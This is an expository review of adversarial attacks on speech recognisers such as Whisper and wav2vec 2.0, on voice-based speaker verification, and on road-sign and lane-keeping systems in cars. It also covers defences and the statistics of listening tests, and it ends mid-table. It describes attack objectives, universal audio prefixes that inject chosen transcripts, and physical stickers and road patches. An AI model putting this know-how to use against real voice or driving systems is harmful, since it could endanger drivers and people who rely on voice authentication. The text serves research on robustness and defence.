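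The perturbation's peak was on average 31 decibels (dB) below the recording's. Every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude, so the perturbation's peak was about a thirty-fifth of the recording's. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room, and they call the perturbation nearly inaudible. They published the clips but did not report a listening test. Relative to the recording, 95% of the perturbations were between −45 dB and −15 dB, and at −15 dB the peak is more than a sixth of the recording's.

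Some outputs needed quieter perturbations than others. A perturbation below −45 dB was enough to make the recogniser return nothing, while turning classical music into speech took −20 dB. Producing 50 characters a second, the most DeepSpeech can output and about three times the rate of ordinary speech, took −18 dB. Longer target phrases needed slightly louder perturbations, but longer recordings needed quieter ones. Carlini and Wagner attribute the effect of longer recordings partly to how easy it is to silence speech. A long recording contains more sounds, so the attacker can suppress the unwanted ones and keep a sequence close to the target.

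As with segmentation, the training loss was not the best loss for an attack. If the recogniser already returns "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", lowering the CTC loss also raises the probability of the A, which adds noise without changing the transcript. Carlini and Wagner therefore kept the timing from their first attack and ran a second one that ignored every slice where the right letter was already the most probable. This lowered the average noise level to −38 dB, less than half the amplitude of the first attack. But the second attack was certain to work only against a simple decoder that takes the most probable letter in each slice. Against a decoder that compares many candidate transcripts, the output often came close to the target without matching it.

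Random noise too faint to affect the transcription of ordinary speech could also make the perturbations fail, and they stopped working when played through a loudspeaker. Versions that survived added noise were about 10 dB louder, and those that survived MP3 compression about 15 dB louder. The fast gradient sign method could garble a transcript in one step but could not make the system transcribe a chosen phrase, because moving along the gradient helped only at first. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the preprocessing and the recurrent layers, and take it as evidence that Goodfellow's near-linear explanation does not hold for audio.

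### Impersonating a speaker

Three of the four Houdini researchers worked with Felix Kreuk of Bar-Ilan University on the related task of speaker verification, which banks use to check a caller's identity by voice. In *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) attacked a network that turns each recording into a list of numbers. The network averages the lists from a customer's enrolment recordings and accepts a new recording if its list points in nearly the same direction as the average. The researchers perturbed only the new recording, since a real attacker could not reach the stored ones.

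The system outputs a single yes-or-no decision, and the fast gradient sign method was enough to fool it. In white-box tests on two speech collections, with two kinds of sound features, accuracy fell from 82–88% to 10–38%, and the share of impostors accepted rose from 1.5–11% to 70–95%. Accuracy far below 50% on a yes-or-no question means the perturbation mostly reversed the network's decisions, not just made them random.

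Kreuk and colleagues then turned the altered features back into sound and tested it on networks they had not used to create it. When the second network had different training data and different features, accuracy fell from 82% to 59%, and the share of accepted impostors rose from 12% to 46%. When only the features differed, that share rose from 16% to 46%. Listeners asked to match altered and original clips were right 54% of the time, close to guessing. The networks shared a design, which makes an attack on one more likely to work on another. The increases are more informative than the final figures, because a system that accepts 12% or 16% of impostors without any attack would be of little use to a bank.

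### Hiding a change beneath louder sounds

A single limit on loudness is a poor guide to what people hear. A faint hiss in a pause can be obvious, while a stronger sound can go unnoticed beside a loud one of similar pitch, an effect called auditory masking. Researchers can use a recording's spectrogram to calculate a masking threshold for each frequency in each slice of time. An added sound should be inaudible if it stays below these thresholds. MP3 encoders also use masking to decide which details of a recording to discard.

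An attacker can replace the uniform limit with these thresholds. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, minimises

CTC loss for the target phrase + λ · ‖max(0, F(δ) − M)‖₂,

where F(δ) is the strength of the perturbation at each frequency and time, M holds the thresholds, and λ sets how much audibility counts. Only the excess over the threshold adds to the loss.

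Suppose the thresholds in three frequency bands are 10, 3 and 1, in arbitrary units, and the perturbation's strengths are 8, 5 and 1. Only the middle band exceeds its threshold, by 2, so the penalty is 2. A uniform limit of 2 would be much stricter than necessary in the first band and still allow an audible change in the third.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took their thresholds from MP3 encoding. They also used a white-box attack, against Kaldi, a recogniser that combines a neural network with a statistical model of how speech sounds follow one another. To deal with the timing problem, they matched the sounds of the target sentence to suitable moments in the recording before computing the perturbation. They report that they could generally hide any sentence in any audio file, with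 much less distortion than an earlier targeted attack, and that the changes were almost imperceptible under the right conditions. They fed the files directly into Kaldi and left tests through the air to others.

In 2019, Yao Qin and colleagues tried to make perturbations that were both inaudible and able to survive room acoustics. Their attack, on a recogniser called Lingvo, was also white-box and targeted. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) class the attack as hard to notice but do not list it among those that work through the air.

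Masking also helps the defender, who can remove a perturbation that people cannot hear without changing what they do hear. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Zong, Chow and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Eisenhofer and colleagues, who removed the inaudible parts of a recording before transcribing it. An attacker who expects this filter has to put the perturbation where people might hear it.

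### Commands that people do not understand or cannot hear

In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published "hidden voice commands", garbled sounds that a recogniser transcribes as commands but that people are not supposed to understand. The attacker creates the sound from scratch instead of altering a recording, and Carlini and Wagner compare the result to fooling images. Whereas an adversarial perturbation is meant to go unnoticed, listeners may well notice this noise, and the attack succeeds if they do not recognise it as speech.

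Ultrasonic injection, the basis of the DolphinAttack of 2017, transmits a spoken command at frequencies above human hearing. Imperfections in the microphone convert it into an ordinary speech signal, which the recogniser transcribes correctly. A person given the same electrical signal through headphones would hear the command too, so the difference between person and machine comes from the microphone, not the classifier. Both ultrasonic commands and the kind described above work through a loudspeaker, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge when comparing them with their own attack.

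### Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and universal prefixes

Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 mostly target two families of openly available recognisers, Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 and OpenAI's Whisper. Wav2vec 2.0 is trained first on recordings without transcripts and then to give letter probabilities for each slice of audio, as DeepSpeech does. Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. Its encoder analyses the sound, and its decoder writes the transcript piece by piece until it produces an end marker. Each piece depends on the sound and on everything the decoder has already written.

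Whisper copes well with ordinary noise and with unfamiliar speakers and recordings, but it is still vulnerable to computed perturbations. According to Liu and colleagues, Olivier and Raj found that white-box perturbations 35 to 45 dB weaker than the speech could severely damage Whisper's transcripts or make it return a sentence the attacker chose. Olivier and Raj computed a new perturbation for each clip, which an attacker cannot do before the words are spoken.

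A universal perturbation works on many recordings, but early ones for speech had to cover the whole utterance. A universal prefix is a short sound played before the speech, so it does not have to be aligned with the words. In 2024, Vyas Raina and colleagues computed a 0.64-second prefix that made Whisper transcribe nothing on more than 97% of recordings, by causing the decoder to produce its end marker first.

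Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, found that a weaker prefix was enough for the two small Whisper models they tested. With a quarter of the original amplitude limit, one prefix left the transcript empty for 95% of clips on the first model, and another did so for 80% on the second. Neither prefix worked on any clip when the two were swapped, even though both models belong to the same family. Most of these figures come from single runs on a small part of one collection of talks, so small differences between them mean little.

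Liu and colleagues extended prefix attacks to 13 recognisers, including Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and Meta's newer Omnilingual ASR. They used white-box access to compute a separate prefix, about a second long, for each recogniser and attack goal, and tested each prefix on LibriSpeech recordings not used to train it.

The first aim was to insert a chosen phrase at the start of the transcript and leave the rest unchanged. This worked on 92% to 100% of recordings. The remaining words changed by 1% to 4% on wav2vec 2.0 and Omnilingual ASR, but by 10% to 21% on Whisper. The second aim was to replace the whole transcript, which worked on 84% to 99.6% of recordings. Liu and colleagues report this only for the eight recognisers with a decoder that writes one piece after another. On these, a one-second sound added before the speech can make the decoder write the chosen sentence and then the end marker,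 so the actual speech is never transcribed. Recognisers like wav2vec 2.0 label each slice of audio largely on its own, which limits how much the added sound can affect what follows.

The third aim was to ruin the transcript. The WER reached 151% and 181% on the two Omnilingual models tested, and about 100% on all six Whisper models. An empty transcript also scores 100%, because every word counts as deleted, so the Whisper figures alone cannot distinguish a garbled transcript from an empty one.

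People can hear these prefixes. For over-the-air tests, Liu and colleagues shaped them to resemble a phone notification or a car horn so that people would mistake them for everyday noises, which is a weaker requirement than inaudibility. Listeners rated them less natural than real sounds of this kind.

### Attacking someone who is still speaking

Another approach computes the perturbation while the person talks. The attacker has heard only the beginning of a sentence and has to disturb what comes next. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, transcribed the first few seconds, had a language model guess the next words, and gave the sound and the text to a network that produced three seconds of noise. They trained this network with full access to wav2vec 2.0. The noise was limited to a hundredth of the energy of the speech it covered (20 dB lower). They did not run a listening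 test, so it is not known how noticeable the noise was.

In the best result, the attack raised the WER from 2% to 35.6%, while white noise of the same strength changed it by no more than 0.2 percentage points. That result assumes no delay between hearing the speech and playing the noise, but the system takes 0.6 seconds on average to compute the noise. In the eight settings with a delay of half a second or a second, the WER ranged from 11% to 21% and averaged 18%. A fixed perturbation, computed beforehand and used on every recording, produced an average WER of 13% in the same settings. With realistic timing, the attack is therefore still more effective than a fixed perturbation, but by only 5 percentage points on average.

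Xie and colleagues also report that their best attacks beat PGD, the many-step gradient attack, which had access to the entire recording. But PGD could tailor the noise to each clip and still did worse than the fixed perturbation in three of the 12 settings, so their version of PGD was probably too weak to show what an attacker with the full recording could achieve.

It is also unclear why the language model helps. When the researchers replaced the language model's guess at the coming words with the recogniser's own transcript of them, the attack usually became weaker, so accurate prediction cannot be the whole explanation.

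### Changing speech features instead of the waveform

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, use WavLM, a network trained on large amounts of speech, to convert a recording into a sequence of features that describe its sounds. They change these features slightly, then use a vocoder, a network that generates sound from such features, to produce a new recording instead of adding noise to the original. They choose the changes by computing the gradient back through the recogniser and the vocoder to the features. The budget limits the total change to the features to a tenth of their overall size, but does not limit how far any sound sample may move.

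They computed the changes on Whisper-small and aimed only to make the transcript wrong. The model's WER rose from 4.75% to 75.4%. With the attack part of the loss removed, the WER was only 6.6%, so the resynthesis itself caused little of the increase. Automatic measures of speech quality fell slightly, and ten listeners who transcribed the altered recordings made errors in 5.5% of words.

More surprisingly, the attack transferred to other recognisers. The same recordings produced a WER of 53% on Whisper-large, 42% on wav2vec 2.0 and 40% on HuBERT, a recogniser similar to wav2vec 2.0. Xie and colleagues found much less transfer for their added noise. Noise computed on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's WER from about 2% to as much as 19%, but left Whisper-small's within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. They attribute this to Whisper's different input, training and decoder, and conclude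 that perturbations do not transfer between the two types of recogniser.

The results of Liao and colleagues show that this conclusion is too broad, at least in the other direction and for a different kind of change. They suggest that features capture properties of speech that all recognisers rely on, whereas a perturbation of individual samples fits the details of one model. This is plausible, but WavLM is a close relative of HuBERT, which may have made transfer to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 easier. The attack was also untargeted, and making a second recogniser return any wrong sentence is much easier than making it return the same chosen one. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work that found targeted attacks unlikely to transfer between real speech recognisers.

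### Playing a perturbation through the air

Sound from a loudspeaker reaches the microphone directly and then again, slightly later, after reflecting off walls and furniture. The loudspeaker and the microphone also weaken some frequencies. A perturbation that depends on precise sample values rarely still works after these changes. The recogniser also cuts the incoming sound into slices, and the attacker does not know where each slice will begin. Attackers usually address these problems by simulating many rooms, devices and delays and searching for a perturbation that works in all of them.

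Protopopov tested a targeted, white-box attack on wav2vec 2.0, using more than 700 simulated rooms. He played each altered recording ten times from a portable loudspeaker to a laptop. The best recording produced the exact target phrase four times out of ten, with an average word error rate (WER) of 9% against the target. Without simulated rooms, the attack never succeeded, and the WER was 87%. Without random delays, it succeeded once.

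Penalising sound above the masking threshold raised the number of successes from zero to four, which Protopopov had not expected. But the penalised version took 11.5 hours to compute instead of one hour, so the extra optimisation may explain the gain. Listeners could still hear the perturbation as noise. The computation needed grew rapidly as the masking became stricter, and he stopped before the perturbation became inaudible.

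Attacks work better when they either don't aim for a chosen output or don't try to be inaudible. Liao and colleagues played 100 sentences spoken by three people through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The word error rate was 7.5% for the original recordings and 78% for the altered ones. This is far stronger evidence than the two sentences Cisse and colleagues published for Google Voice, although all the recordings were made indoors with the phone facing the loudspeaker.

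Liu and colleagues placed a loudspeaker 10 or 20 centimetres from a laptop and played their prefixes while a phone played speech. In an office and a flat, the prefixes inserted a chosen phrase in 84–95% of attempts and replaced the whole transcript in 85–97%. In a moving car, the rates fell to 77–83% for insertion and 73% for replacement. The prefixes also worked when five people spoke freely. In one demonstration, a prefix inserted a sentence cancelling the next week's meeting, and a note-taking program included the cancellation in its summary. The short distance is an important limitation, and the indoor figures come from two speech clips played many times.

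### Filters and adversarial training

Most defences exploit the fragility that Carlini and Wagner observed. Some methods alter a recording slightly and flag it if the transcript changes a lot, because the transcript of ordinary speech usually changes little. Others described by Zong and colleagues compare the transcripts of several recognisers, or compare the transcript of half a recording with that of the whole. Preprocessing is meant to destroy the perturbation before recognition, for example by removing high frequencies. Adversarial training instead trains the recogniser on perturbed speech.

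Liao and colleagues tested several of these on Whisper-small with English speech. The table gives the WER in per cent. VMI-FGSM is a many-step version of the sign method, designed to transfer better. The muting prefix comes from Raina and colleagues. AudioPure is a generative model that cleans the recording. The adversarial training column gives the range over four versions.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AudioPure |
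|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 5.7–5.9 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| PGD | 61.1 | 8.1–9.8 | 16.3 | 8.4 |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8 | 30.3–39.1 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| Muting prefix | 99.5 | 5.9–6.1 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Changed features | 75.4 | 67.2–71.3 | 68.4 | 70.9 |

Adversarial training almost completely stops the muting prefix and PGD, and raises the WER on ordinary speech by only about one percentage point. It does little against attacks that change features, which makes sense because the training used small additions to the waveform, and the vocoder produces a different kind of change.

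Changed features do not always have a clear advantage, though. With another defence, WaveGuard, the WER was 57% for changed features and 55% for VMI-FGSM. With a voting method called PVP Vote, it was about 78% for both.

The low figures for the older attacks may also make the defences look better than they are. Liao and colleagues computed every attack on the undefended Whisper-small and then tried the same recordings on the defended versions, which tests only whether the attacks transfer. Adversarial training is usually tested by giving the attacker full access to the defended model to compute a new perturbation. PGD might do much better under those conditions.

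Wong and Shen found that removing frequencies above roughly 6.5 to 7 kHz weakened their silencing prefix most, while a form of compression common in telephony had no effect. But they had not designed the prefix to survive filtering. Liu and colleagues included random filtering, with cut-offs in the same range, when they computed prefixes to be played through the air, so a fixed low-pass filter would probably do less against those. They also found that clicks or claps over the prefix noticeably reduced its success, but they give no figures and did not test an attacker who prepares for such noises.

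## Later attacks on road-scene vision and driving systems

The 2017 attack on Cityscapes needed a separate computation for every photograph and control over every pixel. Someone who wants to mislead a passing car can't meet these requirements, because they have to prepare the change before the car arrives, without knowing exactly what its camera will record, and usually have to put it on an object in the street.

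### One pattern for many streets

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) showed in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* that an attacker does not have to compute a separate perturbation for each image. They looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that would work on all street images. With full access to a segmentation network called FCN-8s, they tried to make it stop labelling any pixel as a pedestrian while leaving the rest of its output unchanged.

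For each training image, they made a target output by taking the network's own segmentation and giving each pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest pixel that belonged to something else, such as the road. They then ran a many-step version of the sign method, averaging the gradient over 1,700 street images with pedestrians and limiting the change to 10 of the 255 brightness steps.

When the loss weighted every pixel equally, the pattern hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels in images not used to compute it, because pedestrians cover so little of a street scene. When pedestrian pixels got nearly all the weight, it hid 92%, but it also changed the labels of 14% of background pixels, up from 4%. A pattern limited to five brightness steps still hid 81%, and one limited to two steps hid 34%. On CamVid, another set of street scenes, the ten-step pattern hid 84.5%.

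Another pattern made the network return the same street layout for every scene, with 91% of pixels matching the chosen layout. When Metzen and colleagues added this pattern to the input of a second network, PSPNet, its mIoU fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its output overlapped with the chosen layout by only 9.5%. The pattern made PSPNet much less accurate but mostly failed to make it produce the chosen layout. Perturbations of speech similarly transfer more easily when the attacker accepts any wrong transcript.

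A universal pattern still has to cover the whole frame and line up with its pixels, and Metzen and colleagues said that their method did not directly allow an attack in the physical world. Attacks on segmentation have largely stayed digital. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists 29 attacks on machine vision in one table. Three target segmentation, from 2024 and 2025, and all three change the image file. Most of what researchers know about physical attacks on driving comes from two narrower tasks, reading traffic signs and following lanes.

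### What a physical change has to withstand

A physical attack has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, as well as weather and dirt. The attacker cannot alter the background, which changes from frame to frame as the car moves. A change of one or two brightness steps may be too faint for the camera to register, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour in the computed pattern. The car also takes many pictures as it approaches, so an attack that works in only one of them may have no effect.

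The usual answer is to optimise over many views at once. The attacker collects or simulates pictures of the object under different conditions and looks for one perturbation δ that minimises

λ · ‖δ‖ + the average over all views i of ℓ(xᵢ + Tᵢ(δ), target).

Here xᵢ is the i-th view, Tᵢ shrinks, tilts or shifts the perturbation to fit the object in that view, and λ sets the weight given to the perturbation's size. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. Speech attacks that simulate hundreds of rooms use the same principle.

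Averaging the loss over camera positions favors a pattern that works fairly well from all of them over one that works very well from only one. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong sign a probability of 99% from one position and 5% from four others, while a second gives it 60% from all five. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, the first pattern averages about 2.4 and the second about 0.5. An attacker with a single photograph might choose the first pattern, but one who averages over all five positions chooses the second because its average loss is lower.

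### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known physical attack comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real American stop sign so that a classifier would classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They averaged over views that included both real photographs of signs and simulated changes.

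The researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Stickers arranged as abstract art produced the chosen wrong reading from all 15 positions, and stickers arranged as graffiti did so from ten. The graffiti version failed only at 10 feet or closer. The abstract stickers worked against a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, from 12 positions. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph while filming with a smartphone, and checked every tenth frame. The attack produced the chosen reading in 84.8% of these frames on the first classifier and 87.5% on the second.

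Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers and had full access to them. They also cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the share of pictures given the label the attackers chose fell to 70% and 60%, although the classifiers still misclassified 90% and 100% of the pictures.

The cropping started a dispute, because a car has to find a sign before it can classify it. Networks that do both are called detectors. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that altered stop signs did not fool them. Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to fool a detector called YOLO. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions, and claimed to be the first success of its kind.

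### Commercial sign recognition

An attack's success on one car is weak evidence that it will work on others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They presented the work at the NDSS security conference in 2025. By agreement with the manufacturers, they do not say which car is which.

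Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding attacks, which use stickers to make a detector miss a sign. Three published methods had already transferred between academic models in physical tests: RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues, and the later SIB and FTE. None of the code was public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three methods. Their versions performed about as well as the originals against known models, or better. For each method, they computed patterns on two openly available detectors, one fast and one slower but more accurate, and tried them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car recognises both signs, which left 30 combinations of method, detector, sign and car.

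In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign on every run. The other two, both on the same car, hid the stop sign on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, about an eighth of the 51.6% average that the original papers reported for transfer between models. The published ranking of the attacks did not hold either. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had reported success against a commercial car, but it failed in every combination here. RP2 had the lowest published rate, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes.

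The 51.6% and the 6.67% measure slightly different things. The older papers generally counted the frames in which a model missed the sign, whereas Wang and colleagues counted the approaches on which the car failed to show the sign to the driver when it mattered. They also ran each combination only three times. An attack that works half the time would succeed in all three runs in one case out of eight, so the "100%" for the two successes is a rough estimate. The failures are harder to attribute to chance, because there were 84 in a row across four cars.

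The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The signs were temporary and could not have been on any map, so the cars must have recognised them using their cameras.

### Why it matters that cars remember signs

While investigating the low rates, Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory after it is gone. They placed a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. These cars kept the detection until they had passed the spot, whereas ordinary tracking software keeps one for about three seconds at most.

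For someone trying to hide a sign, this is a serious obstacle. One clear look is enough for the car, so the attack has to work at every moment of the approach. Someone who wants the car to see a sign that does not exist has the opposite position and needs to succeed only once. If the car gets m chances to detect a sign, and the attack works on each with probability p, the two success rates are

hiding: pᵐ
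false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working on each of five frames, it hides a real sign in all five about 3% of the time and makes a false sign appear in at least one about 97% of the time. Averaging the success rate over frames would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of this formula to recalculate the success of the three hiding methods, with stop signs measured outdoors at distances up to 30 metres. The transfer columns are averages over six academic models.

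| Method | Full access: frames | Full access: with memory | Transfer: frames | Transfer: with memory | Commercial cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 combinations |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 combinations |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 combinations |

RP2's losses come at close range. With full access to the model, it hid the sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car that keeps track of signs across frames would detect it. The 84.8% of frames misread in the original drive-by test is also less impressive than it looks, because a few correct readings among the rest could be enough for such a car to identify the sign.

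The formula wrongly treats the chances as independent. The light, the camera and the sticker stay the same throughout an approach, so a pattern that works in one stretch will probably work in the next. This makes hiding easier than the formula implies and false signs harder, though by how much is uncertain.

Memory also cannot fully explain the rooftop results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the one car that failed had it. The patterns did not transfer well enough to the car without memory. For the others, the low test speed may have made the attacks less effective. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres at 5 mph, compared with just over two seconds at 30 mph, so each system had about six times as long to make one correct detection. The hiding attacks might work better at ordinary speeds, which nobody could safely test on a rooftop.

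False signs seem to be a bigger threat than hidden ones. SIB also has a version that creates false signs, and Wang and colleagues estimate its success at 87.6% with full access and 64.2% after transfer, although it fools the model in fewer individual frames than the hiding version does. They did not test it on the four cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar attack, using patterns that look like advertising logos or street art to people but that a sign-recognition system classifies as a particular traffic sign. The paper reports that the patterns transferred well to the systems in two production vehicles from leading brands. This result fits the reasoning about memory, and it means that the low success rates of hiding attacks don't show that commercial cars in general are safe.

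### From a wrong frame to a wrong turn

Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign. The car could still stop at the junction, since the driver may see the sign or the car may react to something else. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier work by Wang and others in which attacks made a detector miss its object more than 70% of the time but did not affect a complete driving system. Such a system also tracks objects, plans a route and controls the vehicle, and each stage can compensate for errors from the one before.

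A lane-centring system finds the lane lines in each frame and steers the car down the middle. In 2019, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent used white stickers to make a Tesla follow a false lane, but on a stretch of road without lane lines. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked OpenPilot on properly marked roads, using a large road patch with a pattern that resembles dirt. OpenPilot is driver-assistance software that owners can install themselves, and its code is public.

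A single misread frame has little effect because OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can turn. At 45 mph, even an extreme steering command in one frame moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives. The attack therefore has to push in the same direction over many frames while the steering angle builds up. As the car moves, its camera views the patch from positions it would not otherwise have reached, so Sato and colleagues simulated the car's response when they computed the pattern. With a patch 12 metres long, their method succeeded in 66% of scenarios, while a method that averaged over views but ignored the car's response succeeded in none.

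The researchers took 40 short recordings of real drives, half on motorways and half on local roads, and tried to push the car once to the left and once to the right in each, making 80 scenarios. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, their figure for an average driver's reaction time to a hazard. With patches of 24 to 36 metres, the attack succeeded in 97.5% to 100% of scenarios and took about 0.9 seconds on average.

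These percentages come from patches added to the recordings by computer, with the later frames adjusted to follow the car's simulated path. Sato and colleagues could not lay a patch on a public road, so they tested the remaining steps separately:

- **Printing.** They printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed the real OpenPilot camera at them. The system wanted to steer 24.5 degrees to the left, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. It still wanted 20 to 24 degrees under 12 different lighting conditions.
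- **Crashes in simulation.** The simulated car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions in each scene.
- **A real car.** They drove a Toyota Camry at about 28 mph towards cardboard boxes placed beside its lane. It hit them in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without.

The last result came from trials with no patch on the road. The researchers fed false lane lines directly into the software, so they tested what happens after lane detection fails, not whether a printed patch would make it fail. The car's other safety features did not help. The automatic emergency brake never engaged, and the collision warning sounded in only five of the ten trials, on average less than half a second before impact. The study did not test the full attack, from a full-size printed patch to a moving car leaving its lane. The researchers also had full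 access to OpenPilot, and they say it is unclear whether Tesla's or General Motors' systems have the same weakness.

Full-scale tests remain uncommon. The table in Li and colleagues contains five physical attacks from 2024 to 2026, all with a simulator or a standard set of images listed as the test data. That column is incomplete, since it also lists only image collections for Eykholt and colleagues, who did drive past a real sign. But it suggests that most newer attacks need much more testing before their success rates can be applied to real cars.

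Researchers produced all of this evidence using recordings, simulators, a rooftop and a dead-end road. Such tests can show that an attack is possible under certain conditions, but not whether anyone has used one maliciously on a public road. Finding that out would require crash investigations, police files or manufacturers' records, and a driver whose car missed a sign might never think to check the sign for stickers.

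### What the driver sees

Metzen and colleagues limited the noise in their pattern to a level they thought people would notice only on close inspection. Stickers on a stop sign, by contrast, are plainly visible. The attack in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts a dotted sticker on the camera instead, which leaves the sign untouched but requires access to the car.

When a change is visible, the comparison between people and machines is about how they interpret it rather than whether people can detect it. A driver sees the stickers and still reads "STOP", or sees the logo and does not take it for a speed limit. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers resemble graffiti because they expected people to notice and ignore them, but they did not test this on anyone.

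In a study by Sato and colleagues with 100 participants, fewer than 25% decided to take over the steering before the attack began to work, even with the most conspicuous version of the patch. With the two fainter versions, fewer than 15% decided to do so 2.5 seconds before the car would have left its lane, no more than for a clean patch of new road surface. The participants could see that something was on the road but judged it harmless.

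That result depends partly on the patch's design. The researchers preserved the real lane lines where the patch covered them and made the dirt pattern darker than the lines. Both a person and the camera therefore had all the information needed to stay in the lane, but OpenPilot's lane detector output lines that bent to the left.

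## Whether people notice the change and still understand the input

"People are not fooled" can mean that people cannot detect the change, that they still recognise the words or the object, or that the change does not influence their judgement. One of these can be true without the others. For example, someone can hear a hiss on a recording and still understand every word. A change that nobody notices could still make viewers slightly more likely to pick a wrong label, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) claims to have found such an influence.

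Testing whether people notice a change requires a different experiment from testing whether they still understand the input. In the first, people compare the altered input with the original, and in the second, they write down what they hear. Neither experiment can show that the change leaves their judgement unaffected, because someone may hesitate between two words and still write the right one.

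### The ABX test in the Houdini paper

Cisse and colleagues used an ABX test, a standard method in audio research, to check whether people could hear the alteration. The listener hears two clips, A and B, one original and one altered, followed by a third, X, which repeats one of them at random. The listener then says which one X matches. Someone who hears no difference will be right half the time.

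They made 100 altered clips and recruited about 100 listeners, and at least nine people judged each clip. They report that listeners could distinguish 53.73% of the altered clips from the originals, and conclude that this is not significantly different from chance. They do not name the statistical test they used, and the conclusion depends on what the percentage measures.

Suppose it is the share of correct answers among 900 independent judgements. If everyone is guessing, the standard error is

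√(0.5 × 0.5 / 900) ≈ 1.67 percentage points.

The result is 3.73 points above 50%, or about 2.2 standard errors. Guessing would land at least that far from 50%, in either direction, about 2.5% of the time, so the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. If the result is instead the share of the 100 clips that most of their listeners matched correctly, the standard error is 5 points, and the result is only 0.75 standard errors above chance.

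The paper's wording suggests a count of clips, but 53.73% of 100 clips is not a whole number, so a share of judgements seems more likely. The 900 judgements are probably not independent, though. If some clips are easier than others, answers to the same clip tend to agree, so nine of them carry less information than answers to nine different clips would. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the number of answers per clip and r is the correlation between them. With nine answers and a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1.8, and the result falls to 1.7 standard errors. Even a correlation of 0.04 would make it non-significant.

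However, a non-significant result would not show that people hear no difference. If a listener hears the difference in a fraction d of trials and guesses in the rest, the share of correct answers is d + (1 − d)/2, so a score of 53.73% implies that d is about 7.5%. If the 900 answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for d is about 1% to 14%. This is good evidence that the perturbations were hard to hear, which is a weaker claim than "not distinguishable". The average also does not show whether the audible differences were concentrated in a few clips. The score would be about the same if everyone heard the difference in seven or eight of 100 clips and nobody heard it in the rest, or if the difference was very slightly audible in all 100.

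In describing the test, Cisse and colleagues also do not say which of their perturbation budgets the clips used, so readers cannot match the 53.73% to a particular word error rate (WER). Nor do they say whether the "original" clips had been converted from spectrogram back to sound, as the altered ones were. Kreuk and colleagues, in related work on speaker verification, converted both versions. That makes the comparison fair, but if the conversion adds a buzz to both clips, the buzz may cover a perturbation that people would hear in a clean recording.

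### Other tests of detection

In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues attacked networks that remove background noise from speech, like those used in video calls. For the listening tests, they kept each perturbation at least 12 decibels below the calculated masking threshold. All 15 listeners were audio or multimedia researchers. The table compares their ABX test with the two earlier ones. The last column is calculated as if every answer were independent.

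| Test | Pairs of clips | Listeners per pair | Correct | Standard errors above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisse and colleagues | 100 | 9 or more | 53.73% | 2.2 |
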